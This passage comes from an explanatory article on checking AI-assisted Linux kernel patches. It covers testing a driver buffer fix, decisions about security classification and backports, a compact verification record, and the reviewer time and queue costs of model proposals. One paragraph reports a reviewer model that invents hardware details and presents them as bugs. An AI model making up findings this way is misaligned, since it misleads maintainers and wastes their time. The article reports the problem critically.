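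Next, somebody sends names of 0, 31, 32, 33, 200 and 255 bytes to the unpatched and patched drivers. The last three overwrite memory in the unpatched driver, and the patched driver rejects them. Names of up to 32 bytes work in both. Ada Example has already signed the patch, and the maintainer now signs and merges it.

The person checks who can open the device to decide whether this is a security fix. If any user can, an ordinary program can overwrite kernel memory, so the patch is clearly a security fix. If only an administrator can, the bug is less urgent, but it may still get a CVE under the kernel's liberal policy for assigning them. The CVE entry should describe a length above 32, not a negative length.

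The two older trees need separate decisions. In the first, the callers release the device's lock after an error, so the patch can go in once the six names give the same results there. In the second, a refused name would leave the device locked until the next restart, so somebody has to adapt the patch, perhaps by shortening the name. They then have to test the new version from the beginning. Nobody is known to be exploiting the hole, so both backports wait two weeks while the maintainer watches for reports and later fixes.

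The maintainer of the first tree could replace the model's long explanation with a short record:

```
Bug: length up to 255, buffer holds 32 bytes
Callers in this tree: 2, both release the lock on error
Other functions that copy names: none
Ran: 0, 31, 32, 33, 200, 255 bytes, before and after
Before: memory errors at 33, 200 and 255 bytes
After: refused at 33, 200 and 255 bytes, others unchanged
Not tested: restart while a program sends a name
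Checked by: Ada Example
```

Another maintainer can repeat any check in this record without trusting Ada or the model. The kernel project requires AI assistants that find and fix bugs to state what they could not test, and the second-to-last line applies the same rule to people. If the record turns out to be wrong, it also shows which check failed.

### What the checks cost

Fully checking the model's proposals can use up the time it saves. At the error rates assumed earlier for AUTOSEL, a stable maintainer receives about 16 proposals a day, which take eight hours to check at half an hour each. Reading all 100 patches without the model, at five minutes each, would take 8.3 hours, so the model saves almost no time. Levin's 85 proposals of 20 April would take more than 42 hours to check at the same half-hour rate.

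Checking first whether the older tree contains the bug can cut the review time considerably. Suppose this check takes the maintainer three minutes per proposal and eliminates 6 of the 16. The other 10 still need half an hour each, so the total is 5.8 hours a day, about two hours less than checking everything in full. The maintainer saves more time if authors do some of the work when they submit a fix, but a newcomer using a model may not know which callers matter.

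Checking also causes delay. If 16 proposals arrive every working day and the maintainer can check 10, the queue grows by 6 a day and reaches 120 after four weeks. A security fix that arrives then would wait 12 working days, on top of any deliberate wait. A model can help by moving likely security fixes to the front. But the proposals it puts last may never be reviewed while the queue keeps growing, so someone should also check a random sample of them.

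False alarms also take up reviewers' time. Tabba (2026), in *Citation Needed*, describes a reviewer model that invents hardware details and reports them as bugs. He argues that such a finding is worse than a missed bug because a maintainer has to spend time disproving it. That may be true for the maintainer's workload, but for users it depends on what the model missed, since one missed security hole can do more damage than many hours lost to false alarms.

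Even if every kernel patch has a named person responsible for it, there may be too few people with time to check the patches. When Stoakes stopped reviewing outside the areas he maintains, he divided the patches that used to come to him among four other developers, according to CNews' *Загадили все ядро. Суперкрутой разработчик Linux прекратил работу из-за обилия ИИ-кода* (2026). Those four now have his share to check as well as their own.
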